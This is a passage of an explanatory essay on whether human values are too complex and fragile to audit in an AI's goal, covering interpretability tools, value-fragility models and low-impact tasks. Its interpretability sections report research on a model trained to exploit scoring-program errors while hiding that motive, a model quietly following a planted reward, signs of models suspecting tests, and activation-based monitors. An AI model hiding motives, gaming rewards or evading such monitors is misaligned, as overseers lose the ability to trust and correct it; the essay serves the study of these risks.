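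### How long the reading would take

A fast reader covers about 250 words a minute, or roughly 1,500 bytes. The figures below are based on a 2,000-hour working year.

| Description | Bytes | Hours to read | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearnaley's low estimate | 10⁸ | 1,100 | 0.6 |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters | 8 × 10⁹ | 89,000 | 44 |
| Genome, crops and climate data | 10¹⁰ | 110,000 | 56 |
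| Dearnaley's high estimate | 10¹² | 11 million | 5,600 |

At the low end, one person could read the whole description in about seven months. At the high end, 5,600 people could read it in a year between them, which would be expensive, but a large company could afford it. If reading only meant getting through the pages, premise 4 would be false across the whole range.

Dividing the work among many readers succeeds only if each can judge a portion separately, but page 20,000 might contain an exception to a rule on page 12. At 3,000 bytes a page, even the low estimate fills about 33,000 pages, which form about 560 million pairs. Checking each pair for a minute would take over nine million hours, nearly as long as reading the high estimate once. Some conflicts also involve three or more pages. If the chapters were well separated, people could skip most of these checks. The arrangement of the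 text could therefore matter more than its length, much as it mattered whether Heylighen's 24 criteria could simply be added together.

The shortest description would also be the hardest to read. Any pattern in a description can be used to shorten it, so the shortest program for anything looks much like noise. Textbooks are readable partly because they repeat themselves, give examples and remind the reader of what came before. A readable description of human values must therefore be longer than K(values), but nobody knows by how much. The language model in the table is hard to read because its 8 billion bytes are numbers, and spending 44 years reading them would teach a person no ethics.

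### Judging without being able to state the rule

Some writers on alignment think that human values must be simple enough for people to understand, however long they take to write down. They argue that people can only care about what they can comprehend, at least until they start redesigning their own minds, because a person has to be able to consider something to want it. They also point out that human minds have limited memory and reasoning ability, and that some human values are older than general reasoning itself.

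An obvious objection is that people valued diamonds long before anyone knew about carbon atoms. Defenders answer that to understand a thing, people only need to know how it behaves in normal circumstances, as people in the Stone Age did with spears.

This reply works for spears, but an auditor has to understand a written goal, which describes how to rank outcomes. People can understand every outcome on a list without understanding what in their own heads makes them prefer one to another, just as someone can find a face beautiful without knowing which measurements of it matter. Defenders sometimes answer that this mental machinery is part of a person's ability to comprehend, since the person uses it. If so, the argument's conclusion is true, but it doesn't help an auditor, who would have to follow a description of the machinery.

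Grammar shows that people can follow rules they can't state. The word "she" can refer to Mary in "When she arrived, Mary sat down" but not in "She sat down when Mary arrived". Almost every fluent speaker of English hears the difference at once, but almost none can state the rule behind it. Linguists have worked on such rules for generations, and *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* has more than 1,800 pages. A five-year-old already follows most of the rules in it but couldn't read a page of it. Speakers' brains apply these rules whenever they understand a sentence, yet even adults find a written statement of them hard to read.

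Speakers who can't read a grammar can still help check one by listening to the sentences it allows and rejecting those that sound wrong, but only if they can follow the sentences. "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. But most people hear a jumble because the sentence overloads their memory. A superhuman AI might likewise propose outcomes that people can't hold in mind well enough to judge, and their reactions would then be a poor guide to whether those outcomes fit their values.

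People can also learn ideas without reading a description of them. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, the company's chess program, by having them solve positions instead of explaining the ideas in words. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the grandmasters got better at the puzzles and that their comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas explicitly, though it is hard to evaluate how completely. This is close to McDowell's picture of moral teaching, in which people learn mostly from examples. But the grandmasters were already among the best players in the world, and chess has a clear test of whether a move was good. An auditor who learned an AI's values from examples would have neither advantage, and might come to share the AI's mistakes.

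### Translating a network's activity into words

Researchers study what a network is doing with tools from a field called interpretability, rather than by reading the network's raw numbers. The most direct attempt so far to produce something people can read is the natural language autoencoder, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026 for its Claude models.

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of a word). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two further copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, takes an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to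 produce h again. Training pushes both copies to reduce the average of

‖h − reconstruction‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. The finished tools recovered between 60% and 80% of the variance in the activations.

That objective doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model. They then tested whether the two copies had developed a private code, which should fail when a description is reworded. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning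 of the words.

The descriptions nonetheless contained many false statements. The researchers could check statements about the text the model was reading, and found that the verbaliser often made up details, such as quotations that weren't there. It was more often right about general themes and about points it repeated over several tokens. Training didn't reduce the rate of false statements. A reader can catch an invented quotation by looking at the text, but can't check a statement about the model's goals this way.

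The researchers tested statements about the model's own thinking indirectly. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the descriptions suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line on "mouse" or a word that fitted the new rhyme. In another test, the model saw a line of code that rewarded even numbers while a user asked for an odd one, and it nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers used the same method to change "reward" to "penalty", it gave odd numbers more often. This result was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through the company's public service.

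Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also looked for signs that a model privately suspected it was being tested. Researchers could not observe the model's real belief, so they varied things that should change it, for example by rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests. The signs changed in frequency as expected, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. In a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, the rate of these signs was 16%, though Claude never voiced the suspicion, compared with under 1% in ordinary use. These experiments are decent evidence that the descriptions carry information about a model's plans and beliefs, although a plan for how to end a line of verse is only a very limited kind of goal.

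The closest thing to reading a goal was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do things it believed the program scoring its answers would wrongly reward, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this motive. An AI investigator had to find the single motive behind dozens of odd habits. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and no access to the model's training data, and in under 3% with other tools but no autoencoder. In a typical success, the investigator provoked one of the habits, then found a description that linked it to known errors in the scoring program.

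This improves on *AuditBench*, where most investigators were looking for one strange behaviour, because the target here was the motive that explained many. But the tool did not significantly increase the number of habits the investigator found, and when the researchers trained it on a later layer of the network, terms for the underlying motive no longer appeared. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment. The success rate also matters a lot for an audit. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive of this kind, and uses a method that finds such motives 15% of the time with no false alarms. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 46%.

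These descriptions also fall short of describing a goal, because each covers a single activation at one moment, while a goal has to rank outcomes the model may not be thinking about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the tool can't show how a network combines its representations or what procedure it carries out. They also raise the possibility that a model holds some information in a form it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a planted misbehaviour. The tool is also slow because it writes around 500 tokens for every activation. Running it on every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens, the length of a long magazine article.

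### How legible networks are

Interpretability research used to aim to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable pieces and working out how they fit together. Success would come close to giving an auditor the readable file described in the argument. Anthropic's team has moved away from that aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained on 3 December that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

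Part of Anthropic's reason is that tools for looking inside models are needed more urgently. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who watch only what a model writes may miss more. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going well enough that Anthropic uses monitors based on it, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These monitors check whether a model is thinking about something it shouldn't while it acts. They could catch a model acting on a bad goal, but the absence of an alert wouldn't show that the goal was correct. The change of plan is some evidence for premise 4, since two of the strongest teams in the field no longer expect to read a whole network soon. It is weaker evidence about goals, which might occupy only a small part of a network.

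Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that a newer tool, the J++ lens, identifies the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. But a list of those concepts doesn't show which outcomes the model prefers.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, thinks the outlook for the older ambition is much better than the field believes. For years many researchers held that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. The standard example was an image-recognition neuron that responded to both cats and cars. If that packing is arbitrary, people can't study the neurons directly and have to untangle the network first. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and others had misread the evidence. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that both have.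 Other neurons seem to detect unrelated things because they began with one thing and extended to related ones. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job.

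A second Goodfire post gives some support. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the pseudonymous testingthewaters, reports the post's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. It adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether such methods would work on those laboratories' unpublished designs. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that under 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood.

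Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because knowing what each neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how the network uses it. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of the relevant kind, and so about 3.3 million poles. Ten-word labels for all the poles would total roughly 200 million bytes, which one person could read in a little over a working year. Between 65,000 and 130,000 of the labels would be blank. The rest would be something like a dictionary of the model's concepts, with entries for the Titanic and for home repairs. The reader would still have to work out from the connections between these concepts which outcomes the model would choose.

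## How much a small error in the goal would cost

The length of an exact description of human values matters only if a slightly wrong description would lose most of the value (premise 2). This premise is much more plausible for some errors than for others.

### Futures with one thing missing

The idea comes from *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay in which Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. One lacks only boredom, the dislike of repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that the feelings should be about something real, so it feels that it has helped a friend without having helped anyone. A third puts no value on experience itself, so it makes genuine discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this last case is possible.

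A superhuman mind would not necessarily get bored. An agent that wants as much as possible of something needs to explore only until further searching is no longer worthwhile, and then does best by repeating the best option it has found. Yudkowsky argues that the human wish for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of evolution that most possible minds would not share.

The essay claims that more than one kind of error would be fatal, but not that every error would be. Arbital goes further, claiming that as someone mutates its imaginary 1,000-byte specification, the value that the AI creates "falls off rapidly". The LessWrong wiki compares this to dialing nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't reach a person 90% similar to the friend.

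One wrong digit in a phone number can connect you to a stranger, because similar numbers belong to unrelated people. Whether a small error in a description of values matters as much depends partly on the description's format. In the shortest possible program for something, nearly every bit matters, so one wrong bit may make the program crash, whatever it describes. A long, repetitive text can still be understood despite many misprints. The share of bytes that are wrong is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the values are. Arbital's 950-byte example avoids this problem because the AI lacks one whole idea, the need for a conscious observer.

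### Leaving something out and getting it slightly wrong

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples each remove one component of human values entirely, which tells us little about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace expects an AI that learns from data to make subtler mistakes, such as having a slightly different concept of justice or caring a little too much about satisfaction relative to joy. She doesn't know how to describe a difference this slight that would be catastrophic.

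An example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, helps to compare the two kinds of error. The designers of a system that recommends online content care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true value is

U = A + B + C + D,

and because users have limited attention, the system can only reach states in which

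A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Suppose also that none of the four can fall below zero. The table gives the result of maximising four different goals.

| Goal | Final A, B, C, D | True value | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C + D | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.0 | 100% |
| 1.1A + B + C + 0.9D | 5.5, 5.0, 5.0, 4.5 | 19.95 | 99.8% |
| A + B + C | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 | 87% |
| A + B | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 71% |

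Getting two weights wrong by 10% loses a quarter of a percent of the value, while leaving out one attribute loses about fifty times as much. This fits Grace's distinction, but even the worst goal in the table keeps most of the value, so leaving out an attribute isn't always disastrous.

### When an omission has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when leaving something out of a goal does unlimited damage. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the system's goal depends on fewer than L of them. More of any attribute is better, but a constraint limits their combined amount.

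They first show that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could give up a little of it to get more of something in its goal. In the recommender example the lowest value was zero, which limited the damage.

Their main theorem has two conditions. First, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, maximising the incomplete goal drives utility down to any given level, whatever route the system takes. The lower the level, the further the attribute must be able to fall.

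A case with two attributes shows how this happens. Let x + y ≤ 0, so that past a certain point more x means less y, and let

U = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ.

Each extra unit of x or y is worth less than the one before. The best state is x = y = 0, where U is −2. A system that optimizes only x will keep raising it by lowering y. At x = 3 and y = −3, U is about −20, and at x = 10 and y = −10 it is about −22,000. If y could not fall below −3, U would not fall below about −20. If people regarded x and y as perfect substitutes, so that U = x + y, the trade would do no harm however far it went, but the compactness condition excludes that case.

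People seem to value many things with diminishing returns. For example, nobody would trade all their air for more food. Real attributes may have a lowest possible value, but for health that could be everyone's death, so the damage can be catastrophic even if it is limited.

The theorem covers only goals that ignore an attribute completely. Suppose the system's goal includes y but gives its term a tenth of the proper weight:

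−e⁻ˣ − 0.1e⁻ʸ.

The system then stops at about x = 1.15 and y = −1.15, where U is −3.5. Even this large error does limited harm, because the goal still gives the system more and more reason to stop as y falls.

A goal of x + 0.9y is worse, although it looks better. Near the starting point, a unit of x and a unit of y are worth about the same, so anyone who checked small changes would find the goal nearly right. But the system gains a tenth of a point for every unit it moves from y to x, and never has a reason to stop. A small error can therefore do unlimited harm even when the goal omits nothing, if the goal has the wrong shape far from the cases people checked.

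### Correcting the goal along the way

In one of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, the system keeps every attribute omitted from its goal at its current level, so all its gains are real. But this requires the system to protect what they call "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

The other remedy is to update the goal at regular intervals. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.7 each, for a total of 17.4. Maximizing revenue plus engagement is a good goal at first, because both are low and raising them takes little away from the other two. If the system trades evenly, the total rises to 20 as all four attributes approach 5. The designers keep this gain if they switch the system off at that point, but if they leave it running, the total falls to 14.1, below where it started.

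The guarantee of improvement requires people to see the state of the world and know which attributes are most worth improving at that moment. The system must change things slowly compared with the time between updates, and it must not interfere when people change its goal. It must also give up an omitted attribute only to get more of what is in its goal. If a system could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. In the model, combining updates with a limit on side effects leads to the best possible state.

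So a series of incomplete goals can succeed where any one of them would fail. This weakens premise 2 for systems that people can correct, but not for a system whose goal has to be right when it starts, which is the case discussed on Arbital.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a slight difference of the kind Grace was looking for, though in a world with only three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, worth 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking it to a stepping stone, worth −1. There it can stay or continue to the real goal, worth a large amount M. From the goal, it returns to the common state.

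Let M be 1,000 and ε be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose someone writes a reward function that is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 50 instead of −1. An agent then earns 50 per step by staying on the stepping stone and an average of about 10.3 by continuing to go round, so it stays. Under the correct reward function, staying earns −1 per step, the worst average possible in this world.

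Any mistaken reward above about 9.9, or 1% of what the real goal is worth, has the same effect as a reward of 50. Below that, the agent behaves perfectly despite the error. The harm an error does depends on the available options as well as on the goal. In the recommender example, slightly wrong weights led to a slightly worse result because the system could choose from a smooth range of states. Here the agent has only a few distinct ways to behave, so a small change in the reward can make it switch from the best behavior to the worst.

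Marklund and colleagues define the error as a mixture. Apart from shifting and rescaling, the mistaken reward is

(1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true reward for being in a state, V measures how much reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, and β is the degree of confusion between them. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent ends up with the worst average if M is large enough and ε small enough.

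This confusion can arise when a reward function is learned from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. A common method assumes that people judge options only by the rewards they see. If they also consider where each option leads, the method can learn the value function V instead of the reward function r.

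The theorem applies only to the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. In an earlier experiment they cite, an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent had learned its reward function from people, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. Getting a patient to hold off washing for a minute is progress, but a cured patient leaves, and the AI gets no further reward. An AI that had learned to value the progress might repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

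### How hard the system optimises, and who else has power

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a general argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Two goals may rank ordinary outcomes the same way, but a stronger optimiser searches a much larger space of mostly unfamiliar outcomes, where the rankings may differ. If the rankings are unrelated there, the outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong goal is no better than a random one by the true standard, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to most people. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because someone would still have to explain when and why the rankings stop matching.

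This makes premise 2 much more plausible for strong optimisation than for weak optimisation. An AI with slightly odd ideas about helpfulness and honesty would answer most everyday requests much as it should, but the same ideas could have terrible results if it rearranged the world to be as helpful as possible. Critics of the faces example similarly argue that although a generator produces typical faces, an optimiser would search for whatever scored highest as a face, which might not look human at all.

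The damage also depends on how power is distributed. Suppose an AI with a slightly wrong goal controls a tenth of the world's resources and people control the rest. Its error then spoils at most a tenth of the future, provided it leaves everyone else alone. Dividing power among many AIs is no protection if all their goals are slightly wrong, since each might fill its share with something worthless. They might keep one another from going to extremes, but it isn't clear why people would value the result.

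Extremal Goodhart isn't specific to AI, and Carlsmith asks what it implies about people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree on most practical questions, but the classical utilitarian's ideal universe is full of bliss and the negative utilitarian's is empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would endorse the repeated or simulated bliss in Yudkowsky's examples. If every small difference in values were fatal, most people could not trust one another with great power either.

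In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks their argument proves too much because it would also apply to humanity's descendants, whose values will have been changed by selection and learning. A commenter replied that random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, while an engineer's changes may not. But training an AI on human examples is more like copying the blueprint with mistakes than changing it at random.

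Grace adds that human values cover a range. People would probably still disagree after careful reflection, and even one person could reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Putting an AI with values in that range in charge of the long-run future would be no worse, on average, than putting another human in charge. Anyone who calls that a disaster would have to say the same about nearly any human.

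### Essentials and details

Dearnaley, in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, rejects the comparison with phone numbers because practical knowledge usually has a few essentials and many minor details. He guesses that a bad parent might be right about 90% of parenting, meaning that Dearnaley would agree with about 90% of the sentences in a book by that parent. He thinks the difference between 99% and 99.99% is the difference between a good parent and a perfect one. Zookeepers who were only 90% right would soon kill their animals. Every detail would be equally vital only through a huge coincidence or very strong connections between all the parts. Dearnaley notes that evolved systems tend to avoid such connections, for example by using feedback loops to contain the effects of a change.

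The size of an error still doesn't show how much harm it will do. A doctor who has memorised 99.99% of a medical textbook is dangerous if they believe that large doses of strychnine cure a cold. Dearnaley also concedes that essentials make up a larger share of some fields, such as aerospace engineering, which pushes materials to their limits, and security, where an opponent looks for mistakes. A superhuman optimiser could create both conditions without being hostile. If an error makes a terrible outcome score too highly, a search for the highest score is likely to find that outcome. Such a system may bring about the kind of unlikely situation that parents can safely ignore.

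Parents and zookeepers can also see when something is going wrong. Dearnaley imagines humans trying to raise the children of an extinct alien species, using the books and recordings it left behind. He thinks they would more likely than not soon do better than abusive alien parents, and he expects them to keep improving once the children can talk and complain. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a rough understanding is good enough if someone can keep correcting it.

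Whether a learned goal would contain the essentials depends on the examples. Photographs of faces nearly always include a nose, so an image generator can learn that faces have noses. Arbital's concern is that the examples might never include cases that reveal some important distinction. In ordinary examples, everyone who enjoys life is conscious. A system could learn all the outward signs of a good life without learning that somebody has to experience it, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Text is a better source because people have written about simulated lives and unconscious minds. But an AI that has read those arguments could still have a goal that ignores them.

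### What counts as losing most of the value

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives another reason to think value is fragile. They suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than a sum. Suppose there are ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1. If every factor is at 0.9, the value is

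0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If nine factors are perfect and one is at 0, the value is 0. The average score is 0.9 in both cases, so adding the scores would give them the same total. To reach 90% of the best possible value, all ten factors must be at about 0.99. But if only one factor is at 0.9 and the rest are perfect, the loss is 10%. On this model, omitting one factor completely removes all the value, and many small errors combine into a large loss, but a single small error does little.

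MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider futures in which each factor has a random score, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, compared with 0.48 at the 99.9th percentile.

These numbers are only illustrative, and not everything people value has to be a factor. Consciousness probably is one, since nothing else seems to matter much without it. Novelty is more doubtful. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a person whose life is going well except for severe depression. That life may be far from the best, but few people would call it worthless, so depression must lower the relevant factor without reducing it to zero.

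MacAskill and Moorhouse also use a demanding scale. Extinction is worth 0 and a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go is worth 1, so a future is worth less than 0.5 if it is worse than an even gamble between the two. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, on an Earth with its nature restored. On views where value grows in proportion to the resources used well, this utopia achieves almost none of the value possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion. They conclude that most plausible moral views make a near-best future a narrow target, but acknowledge that this isn't intuitively obvious, since it means preferring a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to many futures that seem wonderful.

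Losing most of the best possible value is therefore very different from a catastrophe. A goal that reliably led to the common-sense utopia would be good by ordinary human standards, even if on some views it lost more than 99% of the value. Whether the ten factors at 0.9 are good enough also depends on the standard, since their product of about 0.35 is above the 20% that Arbital mentions as possibly adequate but well below 90%. The case against auditing depends on small errors producing results that people would reject, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument mostly supports the weaker claim that the results would fall short of the best.

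### The error an audit can tolerate

Premise 2 determines how accurate an audit has to be. If it is false, a rough check would be enough, and people could approve a goal that got the main things right without understanding its full description. If any small error could be fatal, they would have to verify the whole description.

Auditing would be much easier if the auditor knew which parts of the description were essential. Suppose a description contains 10,000 statements, one of which has a fatal error. An auditor who checks 1,000 of them at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If the auditor knows that fatal errors can occur in only 100 of the statements, checking those 100 is enough. An omission is harder to catch this way, because the auditor has to notice that something is missing rather than find a wrong statement. That is easy with a missing nose but may be harder with a missing value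 that everyone takes for granted.

The tolerable error also shrinks as the system becomes more powerful. An audit that looked only at small changes would approve x + 0.9y, and would be right to if the system could make only small changes. A more powerful system has more outcomes to choose from, so the auditor has to check the goal over a wider range. If the goal's scores are almost correct for every outcome the system could bring about, even the strongest optimisation can lose only a little, because no bad outcome scores much higher than it should. The loss can be large if the scores are almost correct only for familiar outcomes or only on average.

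## Whether a safe goal has to include all of human values

Premise 3 is that a correct goal must itself contain a description of human values at roughly its full length. This is plausible for an AI that will shape the whole future by its own judgement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a Sovereign and contrasts it with a Genie, which carries out limited orders. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that describing to a Genie how to cure cancer without killing patients, though difficult, might be simpler than describing everything that is good. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.)

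In the complexity argument, an AI's success depends on how much of the potential value it achieves, with 20% as a low threshold. A Genie that cured cancer would achieve a tiny share of the future's potential value, but nobody would ask it for more. The argument therefore applies directly only to a Sovereign.

Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the complexity thesis, asks for much less than 20%. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that he would accept a powerful AI that completed a superhuman engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He says he isn't asking for an AI with exact human values. He still expects failure, largely because researchers would have to succeed on their first try with a dangerous system.

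Lowering the standard can't make the shortest acceptable goal longer, since every goal that met the old standard also meets the new one. If safety were the only requirement, the goal could be very short. An AI whose only goal was to switch itself off would be nearly harmless but also useless, like the sponge that Yudkowsky gives as an example of a safe object. The goal has to be long enough for the AI to do something valuable that people can't do themselves.

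Yudkowsky's standard is also a way for people to judge a design, but it would make a poor goal for the AI, because a system told to keep a billion people alive might keep them in comas.

### Tasks with few side effects

One way to limit an AI is to give it a task it can finish. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* calls a goal bounded if the system can't keep improving its score with more effort. Even filling a cauldron is unbounded if the score is the probability that the cauldron is full, because adding another sensor or reserve bucket always raises that probability a little. A bounded goal also isn't enough if some part of the system has an unbounded one, such as using memory as efficiently as possible.

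The AI should also leave the rest of the world mostly alone. Arbital's *Low impact* considers a penalty for change, which gives each plan π a score of roughly

task(π) − λ · E[d(outcome of π, outcome of doing nothing)].

Here d measures the distance between outcomes, E is the average over what might happen, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The hope is that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core, unlike a list of bad side effects. Such a penalty could protect the large and unknown set of attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model without anyone naming them.

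The formula fits on one line because it leaves d undefined, and the obvious definitions fail. If d compares death rates and cancer kills ten million people a year, an AI that cures cancer can bring its penalty back to zero by killing ten million other people a year. If d measures the movement of particles, almost any action will eventually change the weather, so deliberately causing a hurricane adds nothing to the penalty. If two AIs have the same task, the measured impact of each could be almost zero, because the other would have done the work anyway.

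Even a perfect measure of size would not separate acceptable effects from unacceptable ones. Arbital lists five consequences that a low-impact AI should classify correctly. One is a lower chance that a hostile AI consumes the galaxies, which is enormous and welcome. Another is a release of radioactivity from a nuclear plant that the AI has shut down, which is far smaller and unwelcome. Any size limit that allows the first would also allow the second. Arbital calls the line between an okay change and a bad one "a value-laden boundary", and says that an AI that has to detect it loses the simplicity that made low impact attractive.

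The main objection to every shorter goal is that words such as "side effect" and "harm" may depend on the human values the goal was meant to leave out. How much they depend on those values is easier to see in a particular task.

### Painting every car pink

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, imagines asking an AI to paint all the cars on Earth pink without doing anything objectionable. The AI would have to make at least nine judgements. Most of the mistakes in the table come from his article, but the ambulances and the reluctant owners are additions.

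| Judgement | A possible mistake |
|---|---|
| What is a car? | Painting everything, to be sure of getting every car |
| What is pink? | Painting cars white and lighting them with pink lamps |
| When is the job finished? | Filling the galaxies with tiny pink cars |
| Which tools may the AI use? | Building machines that go on copying themselves |
| What must stop when someone presses "abort"? | Switching off the AI but leaving its machines running |
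| Which injuries and risks are unacceptable? | Using poisonous paint because it is cheaper |
| Which consequences should the AI allow? | Altering people's brains so that they don't notice the pink |
| Which effects should it ask about first? | Not mentioning that drivers will fail to recognise ambulances |
| Whose objections count? | Letting any owner veto the project, or ignoring them all |

The first two judgements require human concepts, but hardly any human values. Designers can settle the next three with rules of their own choosing, and those rules can be crude. If the list of permitted tools is too short, for example, the AI will be slow but not dangerous.

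The last four depend on what people care about. Most owners would object to a stranger repainting their car, so "nothing objectionable", taken literally, rules out the task. The AI has to distinguish the imposition its operators authorised from all the others.

A safe goal therefore has to include some human values, but not all of them. The AI needs to know a good deal about what hurts people, but much less about what makes life worth living. For example, none of the nine judgements requires a view on how much novelty a good future contains, or whether happiness in a simulation is worth having.

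Operators can supply some of the information about their values while the AI works. Arbital suggests that the AI could sort the expected effects of a plan by size and ask about the large ones. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. That is enough because the AI needs only the operators' verdicts on one plan, not a full description of their values. But the AI's list of effects has to include every one that matters, and the operators have to understand what they are approving.

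Whether a safe goal has to include all of human values depends on whether even simple-seeming tasks raise hard questions of value. A commenter on Arbital's entry on complexity of value asked whether it makes any practical difference just how complex values are. The reply was that a limited AI would avoid the problem of identifying values if there were "simple and robust ways" to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones in such tasks. If painting cars or responding to a pause button already raises hard questions of value, a limited AI has the problem too.

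The table suggests that the answer depends on the standard. People would easily recognise a galaxy full of tiny cars as a catastrophe if someone described the plan to them honestly. They would find it much harder to say how much risk from paint fumes is acceptable. By Yudkowsky's 2022 standard, an AI could badly misjudge that acceptable risk and still count as a success.

### Doing what the user means

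An AI could instead have the goal of doing what its user means. This goal can be stated in a short phrase, and the AI would fill in the details from what it knows about the user. The phrase doesn't specify who the user is, or whether "means" refers to what they have in mind now or what they would say if they understood the consequences.

Paul, a commenter on Arbital's page about task-directed AI, doubts that low impact is any easier to specify than this. He argues that an AI can't carry out instructions well without predicting what the user would call a harm, so it might as well rely on those predictions. Most errors would then be ordinary mistakes. An AI that predicted its user's instructions even moderately well would not predict one that led to the user's death, and it wouldn't need a subtle understanding of human values to get this right.

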